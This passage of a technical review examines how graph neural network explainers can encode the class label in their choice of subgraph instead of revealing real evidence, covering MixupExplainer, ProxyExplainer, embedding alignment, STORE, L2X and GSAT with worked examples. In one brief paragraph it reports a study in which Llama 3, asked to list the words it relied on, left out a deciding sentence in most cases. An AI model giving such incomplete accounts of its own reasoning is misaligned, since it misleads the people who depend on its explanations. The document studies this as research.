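| The whole graph | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 8 |

The code scores half a bit better than the true motifs for every value of α. It is pure label encoding, since neither edge is evidence for either class. The half-bit difference is the information the motifs carry about whether a class-1 graph contains a house or a grid. With ten equally common motifs in class 1 instead of two, the difference would be 1.66 bits. The penalty on information about the input excludes the whole graph, as intended, but it penalises the correct explanation for the same reason.

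This doesn't contradict the theorem by Miao and colleagues that the true motif is an optimal solution for any α of at least 1. The theorem assumes that the motif and the label determine each other (apart from independent noise), which means one motif per class, and class 1 in the example has two. If we remove the graphs with grids and rebalance the classes, the theorem holds and the true motifs also give an objective value of 1 − α, but this only ties them with the code. Miao and colleagues conclude that the objective leads to the true motif and leaves out parts of the graph that merely correlate with the label. That conclusion would require the true motif to be the *only* optimum, which the theorem doesn't establish.

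Miao and colleagues also tested the method of Yu and colleagues, and the results are compatible with label encoding. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the method classified 93% of the test graphs correctly, but its explanations had an AUC of 0.51 against the pixels that form the digit, about what random selection would give. The classifier could still have used genuine evidence from the background, which also outlines the digit. On Mutag, the method's explanations had an AUC of 0.91, so the objective doesn't always lead to bad explanations in practice.

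### The signalling theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a more general result about what they call signalling, where the explanation conveys the class but is otherwise unrelated to the input. They take Y to be the true label, which can be partly random. They assume that a rule h assigns a class to each graph, and that once h(G) is known, the rest of G gives no further information about Y. This covers labels that follow a fixed rule, as well as labels flipped at random with a probability that depends only on the class.

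Not every task meets the condition. Suppose each graph has two features, each present or absent at random, and the label equals the first feature with probability 0.7 and the second otherwise. The probability of class 1 is then 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, depending on which features are present, and a rule with only two possible outputs can't distinguish these four cases. But the condition always holds if Y is the class that f predicts, because f itself serves as h.

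The theorem states that for every positive α, at least one optimal explanation depends on G only through h(G). To prove it, start with any optimal explanation S\*. Discard it, look only at the class h(G), and draw a replacement S′ at random from the explanations that S\* gives to graphs of that class. The replacement has the same statistical relation to the class as the original did, so H(Y|S′) = H(Y|S\*). For the information about the input,

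I(G;S′) ≤ I(h(G);S′) = I(h(G);S\*) ≤ I(G;S\*).

The first step holds because S′ depends on the graph only through its class. The second holds because S′ and S\* relate to the class in the same way, and the third because h(G) is computed from G. The replacement is therefore at least as good as the original, and it has the same average size, so it meets the size limit.

Applied to the true motifs in the example, the construction still gives a graph in class 0 a ring, but it gives a graph in class 1 a house or a grid by coin toss, regardless of which one the graph contains. The output still has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but half a bit of that now comes from the coin toss, so I(G;S′) is 1 bit and the loss is 1 − α, the same as for the code.

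But half of the graphs in class 1 are now assigned a motif that they don't contain. In the proof in the paper's appendix, S′ is drawn using only the class label and need not be a subgraph of G, although the paper defines an explanation as a subgraph. Strictly, then, the theorem applies to explainers that may output any graph, and it doesn't directly cover the objectives of Yu and colleagues or Miao and colleagues, which restrict S to subgraphs of G.

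With that restriction, the selector can signal the label only with parts that all graphs of a class share, but there are usually plenty. A single shared edge is enough for two classes, because the selector can return it for one class and nothing for the other. In BA-2motifs, where the nodes have no distinguishing features, one edge could stand for the ring and two adjacent edges for the house. In the smaller MUTAG collection, every molecule is a nitro compound, so a nitrogen–oxygen bond is always available.

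The code loses its advantage if no irrelevant edge is common to all the graphs in a class, which is rare in real graphs. Suppose that half of the class-1 graphs in the example have an edge of type b, the other half have an edge of type d instead, and they share no other irrelevant edges. If the explainer returns nothing for class 0 and whichever of b or d is present for class 1, its explanations have an entropy of 1.5 bits, the same as the true motifs.

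### Scoring the subgraph with the frozen model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to replace the conditional entropy with the cross-entropy of the model being explained:

minimise I(G;S) + α × (cross-entropy of f's output on S).

The original objective rewards S if anyone could work out the class from it, including someone who knows the code. The modified objective rewards S only if f itself, with its weights frozen, gives the right class when S is its input. The cross-entropy is still H(Y|S) plus the mismatch term, and here the mismatch term penalises an S that encodes the class in a way f cannot decode.

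In the same example, suppose f gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it receives any of the three motifs alone. When it receives edge a, edge b or an empty graph, it gives class 1 a probability of 0.1. The code then scores −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits on class 0 and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits on class 1, for an average of 1.737 bits.

| Selection | I(G;S) | H(Y given S) | Mismatch term | Cross-entropy | Modified loss, α = 2 |
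|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.737 | 1.737 | 3.474 |
| a for class 0, b for class 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.737 | 1.737 | 4.474 |
| The true motif | 1.5 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 1.804 |

The code still removes all uncertainty about the class, but f can't predict the class from it, so its mismatch term is 1.737 bits. Its cross-entropy is no better than that of an empty explanation, and the penalty on information about the graph adds one bit to its loss. The true motifs now have the lowest loss of the three, but only when α is above about 0.95. Below that, the penalty exceeds the reduction in cross-entropy, and the empty explanation is better again.

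The score's comparison of f's output with the *right* class matters. *LLMExplainer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar-looking change for tractability, replacing I(S;Y) with I(f(S);Y), the information that f's output on the subgraph carries about the class. This would defeat the code above, since f predicts class 0 for both edges. But if f predicted class 1 with probability 0.9 on edge a and class 0 with probability 0.9 on edge b, the code would make f wrong on every graph. I(f(S);Y) would still be a full bit, because anyone who knew that f was always wrong could reverse its answers, while the cross-entropy would be 3.322 bits.

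The modified objective doesn't require a new loss function, because GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used the cross-entropy of the frozen model. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier papers justified this loss only as an approximation to the conditional entropy that is easier to compute. This is accurate for PGExplainer, since *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* makes the substitution "considering efficient optimization". Ying and colleagues also called the loss computationally efficient, but they used it to explain a specific class as well. Neither paper mentioned label encoding. The cross-entropy is therefore safer than the conditional entropy it was supposed to approximate, and a closer estimate of the true mutual information would have made these methods more likely to produce explanations that only encode the label. Yu and colleagues and Miao and colleagues also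 minimise a cross-entropy, but they lack this protection because they train the classifier together with the selector.

Huang and colleagues compare their explainer, K-FactExplainer, with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. All three use the cross-entropy, so the experiments don't test the change of objective. The paper traces K-FactExplainer's advantage mainly to graphs with several motifs. PGExplainer selects each edge based on the part of the graph around it, so when two motifs are far apart and either would be enough for the explanation, it can't drop one based on the presence of the other. K-FactExplainer trains several such explainers and adds a network that weights them using the whole graph.

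Huang and colleagues prove that local explainers like PGExplainer are suboptimal in this situation if the size limit equals the size of the largest motif. But the limit in their formula applies to the *average* explanation size. If two five-edge motifs each occur in 30% of graphs, an explainer that shows every motif present uses 3 edges on average, well within the limit of 5. The proof therefore holds only if the motifs are common or the limit applies to each graph separately.

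On a new dataset with two motifs per class, the researchers measured how much of the best-covered motif appeared among the top-ranked edges. PGExplainer covered 43%, and K-FactExplainer with three explainers covered 71%. On MUTAG the AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.915. The BA-2motifs results are harder to interpret, because K-FactExplainer's AUC is 0.821 in the main comparison but at most 0.588 in a second table that varies the number of explainers from 1 to 60.

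### What the corrected objective still allows

The modified loss still has the default-class problem. In the example, f predicts class 0 for an empty graph, so an explainer that returns nothing for class 0 and the true motif for class 1 also has a loss of 1.804, even though it never returns the ring.

The information penalty also still favours whatever the graphs of a class have in common. A house and a 3-by-3 grid both contain a square. Suppose f gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 when it receives only a square. If the explainer returns the ring for class 0 and a square for class 1, the explanations have an entropy of 1 bit and an average cross-entropy of 0.237, for a loss of 1.474 at α = 2. The loss stays below that of the complete motifs until α reaches about 5.9. f does respond to the square, so the square isn't just a code for the label. But the explanation no longer shows whether the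 graph contained a house or a grid, and f was more confident given the complete motif.

A more serious gap is that f may respond to a fragment in a way unrelated to its behaviour on complete graphs. Suppose f gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when its only input is edge b, even though adding or removing b in a complete graph does not change its output. The code's cross-entropy then falls to 0.152 bits, and its loss at α = 2 is 1.304, below the 1.804 of the true motifs. A selector trained on many graphs can therefore still find a code that f happens to classify correctly.

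Miao and colleagues may have observed an instance of this. They trained PGExplainer and another post hoc method, GraphMask, on Mutag and compared the explanations with the known chemical groups as training went on. During the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, both methods selected good explanations, although their loss was high. Further training reduced the loss but made the explanations substantially worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the selector picking up features that separate the classes only in the training graphs. The network may also have relied partly on something other than the known groups, in which case the later explanations would be less wrong than they look. *LLMExplainer* describes the same divergence and notes that researchers usually deal with it by stopping training early. To know when to stop, however, they need graphs whose correct explanations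 they already have.

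## Scoring subgraphs that are unlike the graphs the model was trained on

Scoring an explanation with the frozen model penalises codes that the model can't decode. But the score is reliable only if the model's output on a fragment is reliable, and the model was trained on complete graphs. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a nitro group, whose two nitrogen–oxygen bonds form a far smaller graph than the molecules in the training data. Such inputs are *out of distribution*, and training did not determine what the model should output for them.

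### Right evidence with a bad score, and the reverse

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, report a real case in which their network classified a graph as "house" because of the house attached to it. Given the house alone, the network gave that class a probability of only 0.21. Given another subgraph with less of the relevant evidence, it gave the class a probability of 0.70. The cross-entropies are 2.25 and 0.51 bits, so a method that minimises cross-entropy would choose the worse explanation.

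Suppose that half the graphs in a collection contain a house and that f predicts class 1 for exactly those graphs. Knowing that a graph contains a house then determines its predicted class, so H(Y|S) is zero. If f gives class 1 a probability of 0.21 on a bare house, the cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.21 ≈ 2.25 bits, all of which is mismatch.

The opposite error is to give an irrelevant subgraph a good score, as with edge b in the previous section. Suppose every graph contains a certain short chain of edges, and f gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when the chain is its only input. For any class-1 graph, the chain then has a cross-entropy of only 0.15 bits. Averaging over all the graphs would reveal the error, but GNNExplainer works on one graph at a time. PGExplainer trains on many graphs, but it can still keep the average cross-entropy low by selecting the chain only in class-1 graphs.

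| Selection | Output for class 1 | H(Y given S) | Mismatch term | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, from class-1 graphs | 0.21 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Chain, from every graph | 0.90 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Chain, from class-1 graphs only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both errors would disappear if f judged S inside complete graphs. Among the complete graphs that contain a house, f always predicts class 1. Among those that contain the chain, it predicts class 1 half the time. Several methods therefore add a context to S before scoring it, and they differ mainly in where the context comes from. (The fidelity scores used to test finished explanations have the same weakness, as Fang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*.)

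### Mixing in part of another graph

MixupExplainer, the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from the information bottleneck. Let D be a graph that reveals nothing more about the class once S is known, so that I(D;Y|S) = 0. Then

H(Y|S) = H(Y|S,D) + I(D;Y|S) = H(Y|S,D),

and the objective becomes

minimise I(G;S) + α H(Y|S,D), subject to I(D;Y|S) = 0.

So far, the best S is the same as before. Adding D makes a difference when the cross-entropy of f replaces the conditional entropy, because f now receives S and D together. If D is empty, this is the usual loss. If D makes the combined graph look like the training data, the mismatch term should shrink.

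The condition on D does not prevent D from affecting f's output. Any D drawn independently of G satisfies the condition exactly, because it contains no information about G's class. But if D comes from another graph and still contains that graph's ring, f may classify the combined graph by that ring. The resulting error goes into the mismatch term, which D was supposed to reduce.

To explain a graph G, the method works as follows:

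1. Draw a second graph G₂ at random, whatever its class.
2. Run the explainer on both graphs, which gives every edge a weight w between 0 and 1.
3. Keep each edge of G at weight λw and each edge of G₂ at weight 1 − λw. With the default λ = 1, this combines the explanation of G with everything in G₂ *except* its explanation.
4. Join the two with a few random edges, feed the result to f, and adjust the explainer to lower the cross-entropy for the class of G.

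The mixed graph keeps all the nodes of both graphs, including nodes of G that have lost their edges. It therefore has about twice as many nodes as a training graph.

Zhang and colleagues reported relative improvements in AUC of up to 35.5%. The largest was for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, where the AUC rose from 0.679 to 0.920. PGExplainer's AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.871 on MUTAG and stayed at 0.999 on BA-Shapes. GNNExplainer's AUC on Tree-Grid rose by 32.2%, but only from 0.379 to 0.501, which is chance level.

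The gains were largest on datasets where the shift was large. Zhang and colleagues compared f's internal representations of complete graphs with those of the correct explanations. On BA-2motifs, their cosine similarity was 0.579, and mixing raised it to 0.901. On Tree-Cycles, it was already 0.962. Mixing lowered it slightly, to 0.953, and PGExplainer's AUC barely changed.

On BA-2motifs the best value of λ was 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for adding D. At that setting, an edge with full weight in the explanation of G has weight 0.1 in the mixed graph, while an equally important edge of G₂ has weight 0.9. So f receives a graph in which the motif of G₂ is nearly intact and the explanation that f is supposed to score is much weaker.

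### When the parts of a graph depend on each other

Zhang and colleagues also prove that mixed graphs are at least as close to the real ones as bare explanations are, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof assumes that each graph consists of an explanation and a background drawn independently. Swapping backgrounds then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the divergence is zero if one ignores the random joining edges.

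When the explanation and background are not independent, the divergence of the real graphs from the mixed ones equals their mutual information. Suppose half the real graphs are houses attached to trees and the other half are rings attached to ladders. Mixing produces all four combinations equally often, including two that were absent from f's training data, and the divergence is 1 bit. The new combinations may be harmless if f's output depends only on the motif. If it also depends on the background, the output for a house on a ladder is no easier to interpret than the output for a bare house.

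In chemistry, the rules of valency limit how many bonds an atom can form. Wu and colleagues point out that deleting bonds can produce impossible molecules. Joining two molecules at random atoms can also do so.

### Generating the rest of the graph

A trained generator can instead supply S with a context that fits it. Wu and colleagues built one to evaluate finished explanations. They treat the distribution shift as a confounder, a common cause of the subgraph and the output that distorts the relation between them. Removing edges determines which subgraph f receives and also affects f's output directly. To correct for this, they generate many full graphs around S and average f's output over them.

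*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* introduces ProxyExplainer, which uses generated graphs during the search itself. It has two auto-encoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. One rebuilds S. The other adds random noise to the compressed form of the complement to produce a variation on it. Their outputs together form the proxy graph, which is passed to f. Training pushes the proxy graph to match G edge by edge, and alternates between updating the generator and updating the explainer. Since S and its complement come from the same graph, the method doesn't need them to be independent.

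The proxies look more like real graphs than the explanations do. The paper measures their distance from the original graphs in node degrees, clustering and spectrum, and adds up the three distances. On MUTAG the total was 0.317 for the proxies, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 1.032 for the correct explanations. ProxyExplainer's AUC on MUTAG was 0.977, against 0.863 for MixupExplainer and 0.832 for PGExplainer.

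Two later papers extend this idea. *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) adds formal criteria of sufficiency and minimality to proxy graphs. *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps counterfactual explanations realistic by using a diffusion model, which generates graphs by gradually removing noise.

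A serious objection to generated contexts is that the context can supply the prediction by itself. In the extreme case, S is empty, its complement is the whole of G, and a good generator returns a graph very close to G. If f gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95 on that graph, the empty explanation has a cross-entropy of 0.07 bits. Other selections score about the same, because the generator restores whatever they leave out. The size penalty then makes the empty explanation score best.

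A context taken from the same graph as S can leak the class. MixupExplainer is better protected because it takes the context from a second, random graph. With an empty S and two equally common classes, that graph belongs to the wrong class half the time. If f still recognises its motif and gives its class a probability of 0.95, the average cross-entropy is 2.20 bits, so the empty S scores poorly. However, a context from a random graph may not fit S, whereas one from the same graph does.

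ProxyExplainer has a constraint that should prevent leakage by requiring the proxy to leave as much uncertainty about the class as S does. But the distribution shift makes the uncertainty given S hard to compute, so the paper relies on the design of the generator instead, reasoning that if S contains the label information, changing the rest of the graph is unlikely to change the prediction. This is reasonable for a good S, but when S is bad, the evidence is still in the complement, so the constraint fails in the cases where it is needed.

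The generator of Wu and colleagues has a similar problem. Their formula requires the completed graph to depend on G only through S, but their encoder receives both G and S. An extra loss term also pulls the encodings of graphs in the same class closer together. Class information can therefore reach the completed graph without passing through S.

Leakage is a realistic worry for molecules because the background is often enough for the network to classify them. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) varied the edge weights in MUTAG and found that a GCN stayed accurate when the known chemical groups had low weights and the rest of the molecule had high ones. ProxyExplainer's high AUC on MUTAG suggests that its explanations did not collapse there, perhaps because the added noise damages the context. Running the generator with an empty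 S, or a random one of the same size, would test this directly by showing whether f's output changes.

### Equal predictions from unequal causes

Embedding alignment adds nothing to the subgraph and instead compares the network's internal embeddings of the subgraph with those of the full graph. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, after running GNNExplainer twice on the same film review, represented as a graph of words. The network had to classify the review's sentiment, which was positive. The first run highlighted "definitely win some hearts". The second highlighted "win academy awards", although the review had predicted that the film *wouldn't* win any. A subgraph can lead to the same class as the full graph for a different reason, and a loss based only on the output can't detect this.

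An *embedding* is the list of numbers that f computes for a node or graph at some layer. Suppose the last embedding has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the score for class 1 is h₁ + h₂ − 1. The full graph has the embedding (2, 0), one subgraph also has (2, 0), and another has (0, 2). All three have a score of 1 and a class 1 probability of 0.73, so the cross-entropy is the same for both subgraphs. The squared distance from the full graph's embedding distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the first subgraph and 8 for the second.

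The method adds such a distance to the loss at every layer:

cross-entropy + λ × (distance between the embeddings of S and G).

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, compares four versions. The first and simplest uses the squared distance directly. The second groups the embeddings of many graphs into about 20 clusters and compares the distances of S and G from each cluster's centre, which gives more weight to differences that matter across the data. The third turns those distances into probabilities of belonging to each cluster and compares the two sets of probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The fourth trains a separate network to estimate the mutual information between the embeddings.

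Both papers present the distance as a stand-in for I(G;S), which they want to maximise along with I(S;Y). They derive this from the information that G, S and Y all share:

I(G;S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(G;S) + H(S|G,Y) − H(S).

The paper then drops the last two terms, treating them as mostly a matter of the size limit. But the predicted class Y is a function of G, so H(S|G,Y) equals H(S|G), and the two dropped terms add up to −I(G;S). If kept, they would cancel the new term exactly and leave only I(S;Y), the original objective. The alignment term is therefore an extra requirement that has to be justified by its results.

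It also rewards I(G;S), which the information bottleneck *penalises*. In the example with 1,024 graphs from the previous section, I(S;Y) + I(G;S) is 2 bits for the code, 2.5 for the true motif and 11 for the whole graph. The motif now scores higher than the code, but the whole graph scores highest unless subgraph size is limited.

Aligning the subgraph's embedding with that of the full graph helps with only one of the two errors that distribution shift causes. If f predicts the right class from an irrelevant chain, the embeddings will often differ, which raises the loss. But if f misclassifies the house motif on its own, the embeddings must also differ, because the output depends on the final embedding, so alignment penalises the correct explanation a second time.

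The measured gains were still substantial. On MUTAG, using the cluster probabilities raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.837 to 0.959 and GNNExplainer's from 0.749 to 0.793. The explanations also became more stable. Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer five times and measured how much the six top-ranked edges differed between runs. On MUTAG, this difference fell from 3.42 to 1.15 for PGExplainer, but only from 4.78 to 3.85 for GNNExplainer.

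Zhao and colleagues tested explanations of a network that was known to be biased. They attached three kinds of motif to three kinds of base graph and used the motif as the label. In the biased training set, each motif appeared on one particular kind of base graph 80% of the time. A network trained on this set classified 99.4% of similar graphs correctly but only 76.5% when motifs and base graphs were paired at random, so it was partly relying on the base graph. PGExplainer's explanations didn't reveal this. Their AUC against the motif was 0.711 for an unbiased network and 0.748 for the biased one. With alignment, the AUC fell from 0.795 for the unbiased network to 0.266 for the biased one.

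The drop in AUC reflects a real change, but 0.266 probably overstates it. With random pairings, the base graph carries no information about the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time, so a network that scores 76.5% must still be using the motif in many cases. Yet an AUC of 0.266 means that most motif edges rank below the other edges.

### Fractional edges and retrained networks

The fractional weights of soft masks are out of distribution too. Chen and colleagues varied the weights on the motif and the background in BA-2motifs and found that a GCN was accurate only when both were close to 1. In one graph, weights of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 on the background changed the prediction, though the motif was almost intact. Mixing and proxy graphs don't solve this if the explanation still has fractional weights. In *Beyond Soft Masks*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier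 mixing methods for this. Their method selects a discrete subgraph and mixes graphs by replacing whole structures.

STORE, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the network instead of the input. It runs an explainer on f and selects a fairly large set of top-ranked edges. It gives those edges random weights from a high range and all other edges random weights from a lower one. It then trains a new network, the *surrogate*, on both the original and the reweighted graphs, with the true labels. Finally, it runs the explainer on the surrogate. The cycle can repeat with smaller explanations, usually at most three times.

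The result explains the surrogate, so it matters whether the surrogate works the same way as the original network. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy, each graph has only one valid explanation, and adding more of the graph never changes that explanation. A graph with two sufficient motifs violates the second condition, and one network could then rely on motif A and the other on motif B with equal accuracy.

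Chen and colleagues' own results on MUTAG raise the same doubt. They report that the surrogate focuses more on the explanation edges than the original GCN, which could classify molecules from the background. That may make the surrogate a better network, but explaining it could hide the original's reliance on the background. The surrogate also receives the explainer's edge weights while it learns the labels, so it could learn to use the choice of edges as a code for the label, which a frozen network can't do.

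The methods can be compared by what they take for granted:

| Method | Input that gets scored | Main assumption | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixupExplainer | S plus the background of another graph | Explanation and background are independent | The network uses both together, or they must fit each other |
| ProxyExplainer | S plus a variation on its own complement | Class information comes only from S | The complement still contains evidence |
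| Embedding alignment | S alone | Similar embeddings mean similar causes | The network misreads the correct subgraph |
| STORE | A weighted graph, given to a retrained network | Both networks share one explanation | Several explanations are possible |

### A retest on ten networks

Researchers evaluating explainers have often trained one network and varied only the explainer's random seed. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch for each dataset and explained each one. The table compares their average AUC with the values in the 2024 ProxyExplainer paper, which has the same first author.

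| | PGExplainer, 2024 | PGExplainer, ten networks | MixupExplainer, 2024 | MixupExplainer, ten networks | ProxyExplainer, 2024 | ProxyExplainer, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.906 | 0.847 | 0.935 | 0.729 |
| MUTAG | 0.832 | 0.533 | 0.863 | 0.799 | 0.977 | 0.614 |
| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.555 | 0.845 | 0.584 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.811 | 0.444 | 0.934 | 0.678 |
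| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.664 | 0.758 | 0.718 |

ProxyExplainer led on all five datasets in 2024. In the retest it leads only on Benzene, where all three methods are close to chance. The 2024 paper attributed MixupExplainer's poor result on Benzene to its independence assumption. But in the retest MixupExplainer is no worse than PGExplainer on Benzene, and its worst result is on Alkane-Carbonyl, where it had previously beaten PGExplainer. The assumption may well fail for molecules, but we can't tell from these scores where it does.

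Adding STORE raised PGExplainer's average from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG and from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2motifs. GNNExplainer gained about 0.01 on each dataset. PGExplainer's scores on BA-2motifs had a standard deviation of 0.326 across the ten networks, so the average of 0.672 is uncertain by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.086 gain from STORE.

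## When the selector and the classifier are trained together

The methods in the previous section all work around the limitation that the network scoring the subgraph was trained on complete graphs. Self-explaining networks remove this limitation by training the classifier on the selected subgraphs. In support of this approach, Miao and colleagues argue that a frozen network may not extract everything S contains about the class, so its score can mislead the selector.

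But such training also removes a frozen model's protection against label encoding. In the earlier example with 1,024 graphs, the code of edges a and b had a large mismatch term because the frozen model f could not decode it. A classifier trained on these selections learns the code, so the mismatch term falls to zero. The table shows the loss I(G;S) + α × cross-entropy for α = 2, in bits.

| Selection | I(G;S) | Cross-entropy, frozen f | Loss, frozen f | Cross-entropy, trained classifier | Loss, trained classifier |
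|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.737 | 3.474 | 1 | 2 |
| a for class 0, b for class 1 | 1 | 1.737 | 4.474 | 0 | 1 |
| The true motif | 1.5 | 0.152 | 1.804 | 0 | 1.5 |

The true motifs have the lowest loss with the frozen model, but the code does once the classifier is trained. This is because the cross-entropy now equals H(Y|S), which makes the lower bound on the mutual information exact.

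Such a code can develop by itself. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to return a for 60% of class-0 graphs and 40% of class-1 graphs, and b for the rest. The classifier's best response is to give class 0 a probability of 0.6 on a and 0.4 on b. For a class-0 graph, the cross-entropy is then 0.737 bits on a and 1.322 bits on b, so gradient descent makes the selector return a more often for that class. The classifier adjusts to the new frequencies, which widens the gap in cross-entropy further. A frozen network's output on each edge would stay the same, so this feedback could not start.

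### One pixel is enough

Researchers discovered the problem in work on images and text. Learning to Explain (L2X), a 2018 method by Chen and colleagues, explains a fixed model but scores the selected features with a separate network, the decoder. The decoder receives the input with all unselected features set to zero. Each training step updates both the decoder and the selector, so freezing the explained model does not prevent the problem.

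Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, applied L2X to the MNIST digits and let it select a single pixel per image. The decoder identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. The position of the selected pixel can identify the digit, even though its value can't. An image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. When a separately trained classifier was given the same pixels, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

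Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective rewards this. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalizes each selected feature, then the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input. It infers the class from the full input and assigns a different feature to each class. They extend the argument to uncertain labels, where each combination of selected features can represent a different set of class probabilities.

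The effect was also large on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's decoder was 75.0% accurate, but the separate classifier was only 54.0% accurate on the same selections. About half the images showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is little better than guessing.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had described the same failure in text in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, and called it degeneration. A selector could highlight the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. They also built a selector that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to choose words. In beer reviews, with 10% of the words highlighted, this raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, but the share of highlighted words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86% to 68%. In one review that compared a beer to swamp water, the selector highlighted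 a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". Higher accuracy is therefore no evidence of a better explanation, and can even result from the selector encoding the label more effectively in its choice of words.

### Evidence in the choice rather than the content

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formalize this intuition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation shows the values of some features and also that the selector chose those features. It is encoding if, for some selections that occur, knowing that the selector made that choice gives information about the label beyond what the values give. Formally, the label Y depends on E given the values, where E is 1 if the selector chose exactly those features and 0 otherwise.

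In the carbon-or-hydrogen example, suppose half the molecules are mutagenic. Every molecule contains carbon, so knowing that a molecule contains a carbon atom leaves the probability of "mutagenic" at 0.5, while knowing that the selector highlighted the carbon raises it to 1. A selector that always returned the carbon would not be encoding, because its choice would never vary, but its explanations would also be useless.

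Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. In one, *position-based* encoding, the location of the selected feature indicates the class, as with the MNIST pixels. In another, *prediction-based* encoding, the selector predicts the class from one part of the input but highlights another part that happens to suggest the same class. For example, if a review says that the day was terrible and the film was "not great", the selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative but highlight "terrible" because it is the more negative word.

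In *marginal* encoding, the selected features are real evidence, but the selector leaves out the features that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, whereas a normal level can make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and then show only that image. They prove that joint training with a penalty on the selection's size favors leaving out features like troponin, which only determine which other features matter.

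In an example from Puli and colleagues, an input has a left bit, a right bit and a switch, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals the left bit with probability 0.9 when the switch is 1, and the right bit with probability 0.9 when the switch is 0. If we know only that the left bit is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, because the left bit matters only half the time. But if the selector always shows whichever bit matters, its choice of the left bit reveals that the switch is 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

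This kind of encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review contained two adjectives and a second sentence that determined which of them described the film. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the right adjective but left out the second sentence.

### How GSAT penalises certainty

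GSAT trains its selector and classifier jointly on the information bottleneck, with the true label as Y. The weight on I(G;S) is β, which is 1/α in the earlier notation. Neither term of the objective is computable, so GSAT replaces each with a bound. For the reward, it uses the familiar bound that leads to the cross-entropy.

For the penalty, let P(S|G) be the selector's distribution of subgraphs for one graph and P(S) the overall distribution across all graphs. I(G;S) is the average divergence of P(S|G) from P(S). P(S) is unknown, so GSAT substitutes a fixed reference distribution Q(S), which is called the *prior*. This can only increase the average:

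average of KL(P(S|G) ‖ Q(S)) = I(G;S) + KL(P(S) ‖ Q(S)) ≥ I(G;S).

The selector gives each edge e a probability pₑ and keeps or drops the edges independently. The prior keeps every edge with the same probability r. The divergence between two sets of independent choices is the sum of the divergences for the single choices. This gives the per-edge penalty mentioned earlier, and the loss, apart from a constant, is

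cross-entropy + β Σ [pₑ log(pₑ/r) + (1 − pₑ) log((1 − pₑ)/(1 − r))].

At the default of r = 0.7, one edge costs the following, before multiplication by β:

| Probability of keeping the edge | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.737 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.515 |

GSAT's prior penalises certainty in either direction, and the penalty for dropping an edge for certain is more than three times the penalty for keeping it for certain. The prior pulls every edge towards a 70% chance of selection, so it does not directly favour small subgraphs. An edge moves away from 70% only if doing so helps the classifier. The explanation consists of the edges whose probability approaches 1. An edge at 0.7 has not been useful to the classifier, although a reader could easily take 0.7 to mean "fairly important".

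Because of the noise, the selector can improve classification by raising the selection probability of the edges that matter. A house has six edges, and if each has a 70% chance of selection, all six are present only 12% of the time. Suppose half the graphs contain a house, which determines the class, and the selector keeps its edges for certain. The average penalty is then 1.54 bits per graph. Better classification can save at most 1 bit, so keeping the whole house for certain lowers the loss only if β is below about 0.65. Under the exact objective, with one motif per class, selecting the true motif would be worthwhile for any β up to 1, so the looseness of the bound matters in practice.

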